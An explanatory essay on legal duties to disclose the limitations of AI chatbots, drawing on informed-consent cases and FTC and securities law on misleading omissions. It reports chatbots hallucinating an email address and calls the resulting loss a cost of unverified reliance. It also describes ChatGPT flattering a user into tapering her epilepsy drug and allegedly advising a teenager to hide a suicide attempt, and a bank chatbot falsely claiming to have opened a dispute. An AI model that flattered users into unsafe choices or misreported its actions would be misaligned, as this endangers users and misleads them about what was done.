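# Duties to Disclose the Limitations of Conversational AI Products

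## What chatbots get wrong and where users are told

A chatbot, or conversational AI product, answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program that a developer has trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, from the US company OpenAI, is the best known, and 44% of American adults said they used it in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). Every chatbot has limitations, meaning ways it predictably fails or falls short of what its users expect. A duty to disclose would require the provider (the company that offers the chatbot to users, whether or not it built the model) to make some of those limitations known. The law on medical consent and on misleading trade practices already imposes such duties, and courts and regulators are now working out how far they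 apply to chatbots.

The workplace safety regulator in New South Wales seized $80,000 worth of imported fireworks from Inland Fireworks, a company in Parkes, and the company wanted the Industrial Relations Commission to review the seizure. According to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (2026), the company asked ChatGPT how to lodge the application and, a day before the deadline, sent it to a nonexistent email address that ChatGPT had provided. Commissioner Julian Arndt refused to treat the application as valid or to allow more time, and said the episode demonstrated the risk of relying on a chatbot without verification. The company will lose the fireworks and must also pay to have them destroyed, at an estimated cost of more than $100,000.

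Before it sent the email, the company may well have known that ChatGPT can make mistakes. It would have helped more to know that a language model can produce an official-looking email address without having looked it up. A note next to the address, advising the company to check it on the Commission's website, would have been the most useful. Each of these disclosures requires more from the provider than the one before, since OpenAI would have to know where its product tends to fail and then have the product detect such a case during a conversation. It is far from certain that any of them would have changed what a business did with its deadline a day away.

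### The kinds of limitation

The invented address is a hallucination, a false or made-up statement that a model presents as fact. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle wrong answers, points out that correct and hallucinated responses can be equally fluent and confident, so the wording gives readers little help in telling them apart. Trained professionals miss hallucinations too. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a public list of UK court cases with fake citations, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The list doesn't show how often chatbots invent citations, because nobody counts the filings in which the citations were fine. Testers measure that rate separately.

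Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong. Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, describes the chats of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy. Wan asked whether she could cut her antidepressant pills without telling her doctor. ChatGPT answered "yes, you can absolutely do that" and added that some doctors tacitly permit such a "self-initiated dosage adjustment", especially for patients as "highly cognitively sensitive" as she was. Several medical professionals told The New York Times that they had never heard of the term, so the response was hallucinated as well as flattering. Wan later tapered her epilepsy drug from 400 milligrams a day to nothing on a schedule from ChatGPT, and died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI in October. No court has yet tested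 their claim that the taper contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). OpenAI says that it has withdrawn the model and that newer ones are better.

Outdated knowledge is a more ordinary problem. A model learns from text that its developer collected up to a certain date, and it has later information only if the product searches the web or the provider supplies documents. Someone who asks about a tax allowance may get last year's figure presented as current. Web search has made this less common, but users often cannot tell whether an answer came from a search or from training.

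A chatbot can also fail to do a task without telling the user. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes an early example. A bank customer complained that the bank's chat service had promised to open a dispute and credit the account within 48 hours, but had done neither by the following week. In a second chat, the service confirmed that nobody had opened a dispute and made the same promise, but again did neither. The complaint doesn't make clear whether software or a person with a script was answering. This limitation does more harm as people hand over more work to chatbots, such as filing forms or writing code, because users have usually stopped watching by the time a task fails.

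Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and to steer people in danger towards help, but OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that these safeguards are less reliable in long conversations than in short ones. In the same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. Fortune (2025) reports their allegation that, over several months, ChatGPT helped their son prepare for his suicide and advised him not to tell them about an earlier attempt. Wan's conversation was even longer, with more than 270,000 messages over three years, according to *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) based on The New York Times' reporting. Neither case alone shows that length was the cause, since the same model might have given the same answers on the first day. But if safeguards do weaken, users have no way of seeing it, because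 the screen looks the same however long the conversation gets.

Finally, a chatbot is neither a person nor a licensed professional, though it can seem like both in conversation. Wan told ChatGPT that she saw it "as a friend". Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), he argues that the product had crossed from giving information into practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI replies that it does not intend ChatGPT to replace medical professionals. If asked, few users would probably say that they were talking to a doctor, but they may not keep that in mind while reading a dosage schedule.

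One sentence about errors cannot cover all of these limitations. "This product makes mistakes" describes an invented email address fairly well, but it describes sycophancy badly, because a user who hopes for a yes does not experience the yes as a mistake. It also doesn't address whether the chatbot is a friend.

### Where a provider can disclose them

Providers have five places in which to put a limitation on record, and these differ a good deal in who ends up reading them.

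| Place | What it can hold | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and limitations | Researchers, journalists, regulators and some business customers; very few ordinary users |
| Terms of service | Conditions of use, often with a clause that answers may be wrong | Every account holder accepts them, few read them, and lawyers read them after something has gone wrong |
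| Sign-up page | A short statement before first use | New account holders, once |
| In-product notice | Text in the interface, such as a line under the chat box | Anyone who opens the chat, every time |
| The reply itself | A caution about this particular answer | The person who asked, while deciding what to do |

Disclosures that reach more people generally contain less detail. A system card can include many pages of test results, while the line under the chat box has room for a dozen words. That line is usually a generic warning, a notice that errors are possible with no indication of where or how often they occur. A targeted warning identifies the kind of task, topic or answer in which the product tends to fail.

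Even long disclosure documents can leave out a product's limitations. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding about model cards, the older and shorter form of the system card, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 17.4% of the cards had anything in the section on bias, risks and limitations. The CFPB observed that bank customers could not see how limited a chatbot was when they opened an account, and found out only once they had a problem for it to solve. A warning at sign-up could in principle inform them earlier, but users are unlikely to remember it months later when, for example, they have a rash and want to ask about antibiotics.

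Of the five places to warn users, the reply is the best but the least dependable, because the model has to generate the warning and nobody at the company writes it in advance. The defect that makes a warning necessary can also prevent it. A model that is endorsing a user's plan, for example, is unlikely to object to it. 凤凰网 reports that ChatGPT repeatedly reassured Wan and did not urge her to see a doctor when she was in danger. Providers can also add fixed text to replies on certain topics without relying on the model to write it, but software then has to recognise the topic.

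Some people see none of the five. When a bank or an airline builds its own chatbot on another company's model, its customers do not see the developer's sign-up page or notice. A judge who receives a brief with invented precedents did not use the chatbot. Disclosure to users protects people in the judge's position only if the users act on it.

### Materiality, trust and reliance

No provider could usefully disclose everything, so the law needs a way to decide what must be disclosed. The usual test is materiality, meaning whether a fact matters enough to someone's decision that the other side must disclose it. The threshold varies between fields of law, but the test is easy to apply to the fireworks example. The fact that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes is probably too vague to have affected the company's decision. The fact that it may invent an official email address would have been material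 under almost any version of the test, because the company had $80,000 of stock at stake and could have looked up the right address in a minute. The same tendency hardly matters to a novelist who needs an address for a character. Materiality therefore depends on what the user is doing as well as on what the product gets wrong, which makes it hard to apply to a general-purpose product whose provider does not know in advance what anyone will ask.

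Reliance means letting a chatbot's answer determine what one believes or does, and overreliance means accepting an answer that is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers, eight right and two wrong. A user who accepts all ten has overrelied twice. A user who is scared by a warning and rejects all ten no longer overrelies, but loses eight right answers. Appropriate reliance is accepting the eight and rejecting the two. A warning that only makes people more suspicious can move them from accepting everything to rejecting everything without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

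Trust is an attitude towards the product, while reliance is behaviour, and a user can have one without the other. People decide whether to rely on a chatbot case by case, depending on how sure they are of their own judgment and what else is available. Someone who thinks poorly of chatbots in general may still follow one's advice at eleven at night, when the surgery is closed and the answer looks sensible. Blanchard and colleagues separate skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance. Checking takes effort, so a user may doubt an answer but not check it, and one who does check may still miss the error. In one experiment in their review, measures that drew attention to sources made participants more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the particular false claims they had read.

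Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 500 people to see either a generic disclaimer or a series of cards explaining the risks of using chatbots for health information. The cards lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, and cards specific to health lowered it further. But the cards did not make participants more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. The experiment did not measure whether participants accepted fewer wrong answers, so it is unclear whether their reliance fell along with their trust.

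### What users believe about accuracy

A Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, summarised in AI Directory (2026), found that 51% of Americans use AI for research, but only 21% trust the information it generates most or almost all of the time. Another 49% trust it some of the time and 27% hardly ever. On these figures, about three quarters of the public already understand what a generic warning would tell them, and many of them use the products anyway.

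Pew's survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 also found distrust of chatbots, but its published question about accuracy went only to people who do not use them. Of these non-users, 45% gave distrust of the information as a major reason for not using chatbots and another 30% as a minor one. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of adults do use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, although Pew worded the question differently then. Of these users, 42% said they turn to chatbots for medical advice, 20% for emotional support or advice and 8% for companionship. Asked about their own ability to use chatbots, 37% were extremely or very confident and 46% somewhat confident. These results don't show how often users think the answers are right, but many evidently put serious questions to a source that most of the public trusts only sometimes.

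Chatbots are right about many things and wrong about others, so it may be correct to rely on them some of the time. Users have to know when, and those who most need help with this may be the least aware that they need it. Among participants who had seen only the generic disclaimer, Zhou and colleagues found that those who understood language models less reported both more trust in them and more confidence in deciding when to rely on them. The result calls for some caution because the researchers recruited through an online panel and measured understanding with just two questions. If it holds up, a duty to announce that errors are possible would mostly give users information they already believe, and would do little for those who are confident and mistaken.

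A worthwhile duty to disclose would need to specify which limitations providers must disclose, to whom, and what effect the disclosure should have. Invented citations, flattering agreement and unfinished tasks call for quite different statements. The disclosure could be owed to the user, the business that builds on the model, or the regulator, who can read a system card and act on it. The intended effect matters because a disclosure can satisfy a lawyer and lower the trust people report in a survey without stopping them from accepting the same wrong answers.

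## Informed consent: which risks a doctor must disclose

Courts have developed the idea of materiality most fully in medical cases, where a patient agrees to a risk on the word of a doctor who knows far more about it. Consumer and securities law have their own versions. Under the older, professional standard, doctors had to mention the risks that doctors customarily mentioned. The best-known statement of this standard, from the 1957 English trial *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, is that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors do something different.

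A serious argument for letting the medical profession decide what to disclose was that fear can make patients worse, or lead them to refuse an operation they need. If health is the goal, how much to tell a patient looks like a clinical decision, much like the choice of a drug. But the High Court of Australia pointed out in *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992) that if medical opinion settles what a patient should hear, it makes no difference that the patient asked. English judges partly fixed this by requiring doctors to answer direct questions truthfully, which gave more protection to patients who already knew what to ask.

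### Canterbury v. Spence and the reasonable patient

Jerry Canterbury was 19 when he developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. William Spence, a neurosurgeon, suspected a ruptured disc and recommended a laminectomy, an operation that removes part of a vertebra. Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, and Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". The day after the surgery, in February 1959, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. A second operation helped somewhat, but he still needed crutches when his case went to trial nine years later.

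Spence testified that about 1% of laminectomies lead to paralysis even without a fall. He did not tell patients this because he thought it would deter many of them from surgery they needed. The trial judge ended the case without sending it to the jury. The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), which became the classic statement of the reasonable-patient standard.

Most American courts at the time still used medical custom to decide which risks a doctor had to disclose. The D.C. Circuit doubted that any real custom existed, and suspected that doctors who testified to one were often giving their own opinions. It also thought custom was the wrong standard because, although doctors are trained to judge how likely paralysis is, the patient should decide whether to run that risk to be rid of back pain. The court therefore held that a risk is material if a reasonable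 person in the patient's situation, as far as the doctor knows or should know it, would probably consider the risk important in deciding about the treatment. It rejected a broader rule, which would have required doctors to disclose whatever the individual patient would find important, because doctors cannot read patients' minds.

The test has no numerical threshold. A D.C. Circuit footnote lists earlier cases in which courts had required doctors to disclose a 3% chance of death, paralysis or other injury and a 1% chance of hearing loss. Other courts had excused doctors for not disclosing a 1.5% chance of losing an eye and a 1 in 800,000 chance of aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow. The decisions were inconsistent partly because courts had not settled on one test. Doctors need not disclose dangers that the patient has already discovered or that people of average sophistication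 already know about, such as infection after surgery.

The court recognised two exceptions. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without discussing risks, although they should try to reach a relative if there is time. They may also withhold information that would harm the patient, for example by causing so much distress that the patient cannot decide rationally. This second exception, often called therapeutic privilege, does not allow doctors to stay silent to keep a patient from refusing treatment, which was roughly Spence's reason.

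To recover damages, the patient must show that the doctor breached this duty, that the undisclosed risk materialised, and that disclosure would have led to a different decision. The court judged the last point by what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, not by the patient's own testimony, because anyone who has been paralysed will probably believe they would have refused treatment. Canterbury got a new trial, but Spence ultimately won the case, according to Valley News.

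### Rogers, Montgomery and the particular patient

The risk in the Australian case was about 140 times smaller. Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at age nine. Christopher Rogers, an eye surgeon, told her that an operation would improve its appearance and probably restore significant sight. Instead she developed sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation of the other eye that follows about 1 in 14,000 such operations, and lost the sight in her good eye.

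Whitaker had questioned Rogers "incessantly" about possible complications. The day before surgery she asked whether something could be put over her good eye to protect it. She never asked specifically whether operating on one eye could damage the other, and some doctors testified that only this question would have required a doctor to mention sympathetic ophthalmia. The High Court of Australia called that opinion "curious" and left in place an award of more than A$808,000. It held that a risk is also material if the doctor is or should be aware that the particular patient would attach significance to it. Whitaker's evident fear for her good eye met this test, even though she had not known to ask about the specific risk.

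The UK Supreme Court adopted the same rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to produce large babies with broad shoulders. For diabetic mothers, the risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis, was 9–10%. The chance of a nerve injury to the baby's arm was about 0.2%, and of cerebral palsy or death less than 0.1%. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't mention shoulder dystocia because she considered the risk of a grave outcome very small. She also believed that women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was not in their interests. Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. Her son was starved of oxygen during delivery and was born with cerebral palsy.

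The Scottish courts had rejected her claim, partly because they looked at the small chance of grave injury. The UK Supreme Court held that they had picked the wrong risk. Shoulder dystocia is an emergency that can injure the mother and require brutal procedures, and a woman would want to know about a 9–10% chance of it even if most babies come through unharmed. The court then set out a test with two alternative limbs:

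- whether the risk would probably matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position;
- whether the doctor is, or should reasonably be, aware that it would probably matter to this particular patient.

The judges added that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages", because it also depends on what the injury would do to the patient's life, how much the patient wants the benefit, and the alternatives and their risks. They required doctors to have a dialogue with patients in terms they can follow, and said that "bombarding the patient with technical information" or collecting a signature does not discharge the duty. Patients may decline to hear about the risks, and exceptions remain for necessity and for disclosure that would seriously harm the patient's health. The judges accepted that the new rule would make the results of lawsuits harder to predict, but thought this acceptable in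 order to protect patients from risks they would have chosen to avoid.

To decide causation, the UK Supreme Court asked what Montgomery herself would probably have chosen, a test more focused on the individual patient than the D.C. Circuit's. The best evidence came from her doctor, McLellan, who had testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean if told of the risk. McLellan had given this as her reason for not telling her.

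*Montgomery* requires doctors to disclose reasonable alternatives as well as risks. Eight years later, the court had to decide who determines which alternatives are reasonable. Neil McCulloch had been in hospital twice with chest pains. His cardiologist did not discuss anti-inflammatory drugs with him because he was not in pain when she saw him and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died the day after his second discharge. His family argued that the court should decide, with the patient in mind, which treatments he should have been told about.

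In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court rejected the argument and kept the professional standard for this question. The court gave the example of a condition with ten possible treatments. If a doctor considers only four of them reasonable, and a responsible body of medical opinion supports that view, the doctor need not mention the other six. The doctor must tell the patient about all four, including the three the doctor does not recommend, with their advantages and material risks, and about having no treatment if that is also reasonable. According to the court's page on the appeal, the family would have lost anyway, because both lower courts had found that the family had not proved the omission caused his death.

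The professional standard also governs which risks a doctor should have known about. In *Duce*, a 2018 English case that the UK Supreme Court has approved, a woman suffered chronic pain after a hysterectomy. Her claim failed partly because gynaecologists at the time of her operation did not understand that risk well enough to warn of it. The profession therefore determines which risks exist and which treatments are sensible, and the court decides which of those risks the doctor should have disclosed.

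### How much patients understand

*Montgomery* makes comprehension part of the duty, so how much people understand matters. Much of the research is on clinical trial volunteers, who usually get a long form and some explanation. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested participants' knowledge instead of asking whether they felt informed. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 7% understood the side effects. In an American study of cancer patients, 20% understood that the benefit was uncertain and that taking part carried additional risks. Results elsewhere were much better. In a large study in Botswana, around nine in ten participants understood the risks.

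In one Argentine study in the review, most participants remembered reading the whole consent form and 51.4% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high on a test. These results are a particular problem for any system that relies on a click or a signature, since people who wrongly believe they have understood a warning have no reason to reread it.

A larger analysis found better understanding on average. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies and found that 75.8% of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time. *Broad consent in the emergency department*, a later study that cites the analysis, reports that 52.1% understood the least understood component. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska think ordinary patients probably understand less than trial participants,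 because researchers explain more carefully. That is plausible, but their review did not test it.

Some recent results are more encouraging. Participants in a Romanian study, *Understanding Informed Consent*, scored an average of 6.81 out of 8 after reading a standard scenario, although the test has no validated pass mark. *The Influence of Anesthesiologist Gender and Experience on Risk Understanding* analyses a trial of online education before anaesthesia. Patients in the trial recalled a median of 12 out of 15 risks straight after a consultation, but their anaesthetists had told them about a median of 9. Some of that recall must have come from elsewhere, perhaps general knowledge or guessing, so it is weak evidence of how well the conversation worked.

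Specific information seems to help patients' understanding in some respects. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice*, a review of surgical forms, describes a project with 160 orthopaedic patients. Understanding of knee replacement was 82% among those who received a form about their own operation as well as the standard form, and 58% among those who received only the standard form. In a randomised trial with 100 prostate patients, a specific form improved their estimates of the chance of needing another operation but made no difference to their understanding of the likely benefit.

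*Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* reports that interactive methods appear to work better, especially when patients get feedback or explain the information back in their own words. Doctors seldom ask for such explanations. In a 2021 survey, 17% of internal medicine residents said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans. A chatbot could easily ask every time, though users might find it tiresome.

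### One question about a dose

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she takes lithium for bipolar disorder. Later in the conversation, she asks how many 400-milligram ibuprofen tablets she can take in a day for back pain. The chatbot answers three, the usual adult limit without a prescription. That answer is right for most adults but dangerous for her, because ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood, sometimes to a toxic level.

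Under a professional standard, a court would ask what chatbot providers customarily disclose. If they all print much the same warning under the chat box that the chatbot can make mistakes, that warning would be enough. Providers would in effect set their own duty, which is the D.C. Circuit's main objection to letting medical custom set the standard.

The reasonable-patient test gives a different result. The generic line would do very little, since most of the public already doubts what chatbots say, and the D.C. Circuit did not require doctors to mention what everyone knows. A reasonable person about to take a drug would want a more specific warning that the chatbot may give a standard dose without taking other medicines into account. The exact failure rate would matter less than one might expect, because poisoning is serious, asking a chatbot saves only a few minutes, and a pharmacist can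 check the dose at little or no cost. When checking is that easy, even a small chance of error is probably material. As in *Montgomery*, much also depends on which risk one counts. The chance that a chatbot overlooks an interaction will be much larger than the chance that someone dies from it, so a provider that disclosed only the risk of death would make the product look safer than a user has reason to think it is.

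A provider could put this narrower warning in a sign-up notice, because it applies to anyone who asks about medicines. Such a notice can meet the first limb only roughly. It must also serve people who will ask about a tenancy or a tax return, so the provider must either add warnings for those subjects, until the notice becomes the mass of information that the UK Supreme Court said does not discharge the duty, or return to a general sentence about mistakes.

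A sign-up notice cannot meet the second limb, because the provider wrote it before the woman mentioned lithium. The reply comes after her message and could take it into account. She has not asked about interactions, but Whitaker had not asked about sympathetic ophthalmia either, and it was enough that Whitaker's surgeon had heard what she was afraid of.

A court might hesitate to hold that the provider "should reasonably be aware" of what a user has said in the way a surgeon is aware of what a patient says, because nobody at the company has read the conversation. But the product uses earlier messages to tailor its answers, so it would be strange to disregard them when they call for a warning. The argument for awareness is weaker where the model can no longer access an earlier chat, or where it is unclear whose medicine the user was describing.

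The other difficulty is that a model that connected lithium with ibuprofen would advise her not to take the ibuprofen. That is good medical advice, but it discloses a risk of the drug rather than a limitation of the product. A model that misses the connection will probably also miss the need for a warning. Disclosing the product's limitation is most useful between these two cases, when the software can recognise that someone on other medication is asking about a dose but cannot reliably answer. The reply could then state that the figure is general, that it has not been checked against her lithium, and that a pharmacist can check it.

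Causation is also a reason to put the disclosure in the reply. A prudent person told this when asking would very likely ring the pharmacist, and so would most actual users. It is much harder to show that a sentence the user accepted at sign-up eight months earlier would have changed what she did.

The parts of the law that still follow professional opinion are the hardest to apply to conversational AI. Pharmacists and doctors have accepted views about which painkillers are suitable for someone on lithium, and a court could rely on those. It is less clear who would decide which failures a provider should have known about. If developers seldom test for missed drug interactions, a provider could argue, as the hospital did successfully in *Duce*, that the risk was not understood well enough to require a warning. A duty to disclose would then discourage providers from testing, unless they also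 had a duty to test.

### How far a provider resembles a doctor

The analogy between doctors and chatbots is weakest in their relationships with the people they advise. The D.C. Circuit based the duty to disclose partly on the patient's trust and dependence, which it thought demanded more than an ordinary commercial dealing does. Lawyers call such a relationship fiduciary when one side has to act in the other's interest. Chatbots currently have no fiduciary duty to their users, according to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which proposes designing them as if they did. A fiduciary chatbot would at a minimum have to disclose conflicts of interest. This requirement could be relevant to sycophancy if a provider gains from longer conversations and flattery prolongs them, but it would not by itself cover an overlooked drug interaction.

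Physical contact is another difference between a doctor and a chatbot, but it matters less than it seems. In the High Court of Australia's view, consent to being touched is valid once the patient knows in broad terms what the procedure is. Failure to warn of a risk is instead a matter of negligence, the law of carelessness. The warning protects the patient's choice, and a woman using a chatbot to decide how many tablets to take also has a choice to make. She would still have to persuade a court that the chatbot's provider owed her a duty of care, which nobody disputed in the medical cases.

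Another difference is that the medical cases concern risks of the treatment. None of the four judgments required doctors to disclose how often their own advice is wrong, which is close to what a duty to disclose a chatbot's limitations would require. In a near parallel in *Montgomery*, McLellan estimated the baby's weight by ultrasound but did not allow for the method's margin of error, which she knew was 10% either way. The judges recorded this, but they based their finding that she should have warned Montgomery on the risk of shoulder dystocia. Consent law is therefore a better guide to which facts matter to a decision than to whether advisers must volunteer how unreliable they are.

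Doctors usually know what decision the patient is facing. A chatbot provider initially knows only that someone has opened an account, though it can learn more during a conversation. OpenAI's product had three years of Bowen Wan's messages, more than many doctors ever hear from a patient. Most users tell a chatbot far less, and a single question about ibuprofen reveals almost nothing about the person asking. This suggests a duty to disclose that is rather weak for a first message and grows with what the user has typed.

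Several writers want to extend informed consent to AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical questions, argues that disclosure should be proportionate to materiality. It says patients should generally be told when AI meaningfully influences their diagnosis or treatment, and when a chatbot deals with them directly. They should also be told about important limitations and the possibility of error. *Informed Consent in AI-Augmented Dentistry and Dental Research* found that some authors think it is enough to tell patients that AI is involved, while others also want patients told about its limitations, how well it has been validated and its potential for bias. Few of the sources it reviewed specify what to say.

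The legal scholar Glenn Cohen argued in 2020 that informed consent under US law does not require doctors to disclose that they use medical machine learning. *Data over dialogue* (2025) replies that the case for several narrow legal duties is stronger than Cohen suggests, and also defends an ethical duty. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* argues that autonomy gives patients strong claims over what happens to their bodies and their health information, but no unrestricted right to decide which tools a clinician may use to think. It still supports telling patients that a language model is involved, what it does and how uncertain its output is.

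These objections are weaker when applied to a consumer chatbot. A doctor who consults a model can check its answer and remains responsible to the patient, so there is some reason to treat the model as one more aid. The woman with the ibuprofen gets her answer without a clinician involved. She needs information about the advice itself, and she is the only person in a position to check it.

The timing her case calls for also has some support. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) argues that consent should not be a single decision before the conversation starts, because what a user gives away changes as it goes on. The paper is about privacy and does not establish whether people would behave differently if they were told. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) found that chatbot users and mental health professionals both strongly wanted an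 explanation of the system's limits before users engage deeply. One user wanted something "as close as informed consent", even if the product had to force people through a brief explanation.

One of the professionals compared such an explanation to the label on a medicine. For a sign-up notice, a medicine label is probably a better comparison than a conversation in the consulting room, because drug manufacturers, like chatbot providers, write for people they have never met. But a patient who takes lithium can also ask a pharmacist, who knows the patient takes it and can point to the line on the label that applies.

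## Misleading omissions in US law and the FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

US consumer law applies to companies that sell to people they have never met, and it asks less of them than consent law asks of a doctor. A seller need not volunteer everything a customer would like to know, but it must not mislead customers, and it can do that by leaving something out. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) condensed decades of decisions into a test for deception that it still uses. The test has three elements:

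- a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers, whether or not it has misled anyone yet;
- the consumers it would mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choice of a product or their conduct regarding it.

This definition is useful for chatbots because it includes the word "conduct". Many users pay nothing, and a limitation that would not stop them from opening an account can still change what they do with an answer. The FTC cites its complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate oil filter installation instructions, which mattered to owners after they had bought the car.

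The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it treats claims and omissions as material if they significantly involve health or safety. It usually presumes the same of claims and omissions about a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose, efficacy and cost. It also presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the information to evaluate the product. In other cases it may need evidence, such as a consumer survey. A provider that has measured how often its chatbot gives wrong drug doses would therefore find it hard to argue that the result is immaterial. The FTC would still have to show that omitting the result was likely to mislead consumers.

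The 1983 statement warns that consumers may only glance at a headline, and that fine print and routine disclaimers may not correct a misleading one. Listerine's makers said that the mouthwash did not absolutely prevent colds but promised fewer of them, and the FTC held that the caution did not correct the false message. Small print can be enough for a minor qualification. But if a provider advertises its chatbot as an expert, a line saying that it can make mistakes is more than a minor qualification, because it concerns whether the product does what the advertisement says.

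### International Harvester and three kinds of omission

The FTC's main decision on silence is *International Harvester* (1984), which concerned the company's petrol tractors. If a driver loosened the fuel cap while the engine was hot, fuel could shoot out of the tank and catch fire. Over some forty years and about 1.3 million tractors, this had injured at least 12 people, one of them fatally. The company had understood the hazard for years before it wrote to owners about it. The FTC had to decide whether the company's earlier silence was deceptive, unfair or neither, and it distinguished three kinds of omission.

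A half-truth is a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. If a provider advertises its chatbot's score on a medical licensing exam without mentioning that the chatbot often overlooks drug interactions, the advertisement may be deceptive even if the score is accurate. A provider that makes more claims about its product therefore has to include more qualifications.

A company can also deceive by staying silent, because offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose. The FTC treats failure to disclose that it is not as deception. Selling a chatbot as a tax assistant without disclosing that it still used last year's allowances would probably be deceptive, even if the company had never mentioned accuracy. The FTC did not find this kind of deception in International Harvester's sale of tractors, because fuel accidents were so rare that it considered the tractors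 reasonably fit for use. It is harder to say what purpose a general-purpose chatbot is sold for. Its wrong answers are much more common than the tractors' fuel accidents, but a chatbot that helps with most of what people ask is not obviously unfit.

A pure omission occurs when a seller stays silent about a fact and the silence does not make anything the seller has said or implied misleading. The FTC declined to call pure omissions deceptive because customers can have wrong ideas about an endless number of things, and a seller who fails to correct one of them has not necessarily tried to exploit it. The FTC asks instead whether the silence is unfair. Under a test that the FTC set out in 1980 and Congress later wrote into the Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition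 do not outweigh it. EU consumer law, by contrast, has a separate rule on misleading omissions.

The FTC found that the company's failure to warn owners was an unfair practice because the injuries, though few, were severe, and writing to owners would have cost little by comparison. The company's best argument was that farmers could protect themselves by not removing a hot fuel cap, which most already knew was good practice. The FTC answered that people can reasonably avoid a harm only if they understand why the precaution is necessary, and farmers did not know that the tank could spray burning fuel over them. It issued no order because the company had already notified owners.

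This reasoning fits the fireworks company in New South Wales fairly well. Like the farmers, the company could have avoided its loss with a simple precaution but may not have known what could go wrong or how badly. An American regulator could therefore argue that a generic warning leaves the harm hard to avoid. The provider would reply that everyone knows to check an address before a legal deadline, which is more plausible than saying that farmers know about fuel pressure.

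### Probability and magnitude in securities law

American securities law draws a similar line between half-truths and silence, and it has a better-developed account of how to assess uncertain facts. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. A fact that investors already know adds little to that mix.

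*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) concerned a company that had denied being in merger talks while they were under way. Because nobody could know whether the talks would succeed, the Court said that materiality depended on both the probability of the merger and its magnitude for the company. A chatbot's errors can be weighed in the same way. If a chatbot invents 1 in 100 of the official email addresses it supplies, a company with $80,000 of stock at stake faces an expected loss of $800 if it does not check the address. If the same chatbot answers 1 in 5 questions about cooking times wrongly, a cook with $10 of ingredients faces an expected loss of $2. The expected loss from the rarer error is 400 times as large, so a provider that disclosed only its chatbot's most frequent errors could leave out the ones that matter most. The Court did not require this kind of calculation, and a provider seldom knows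 how much its users have at stake.

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), the main rule against misleading statements, even if another regulation required the company to disclose the fact. They can sue over a half-truth. The Court illustrated the difference with a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake, which is an omission, and one who tells them that he had dessert, which is a half-truth. The company in the case stored heavy fuel oil and had not discussed a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel. Its share price fell sharply when it later reported a drop in storage business.

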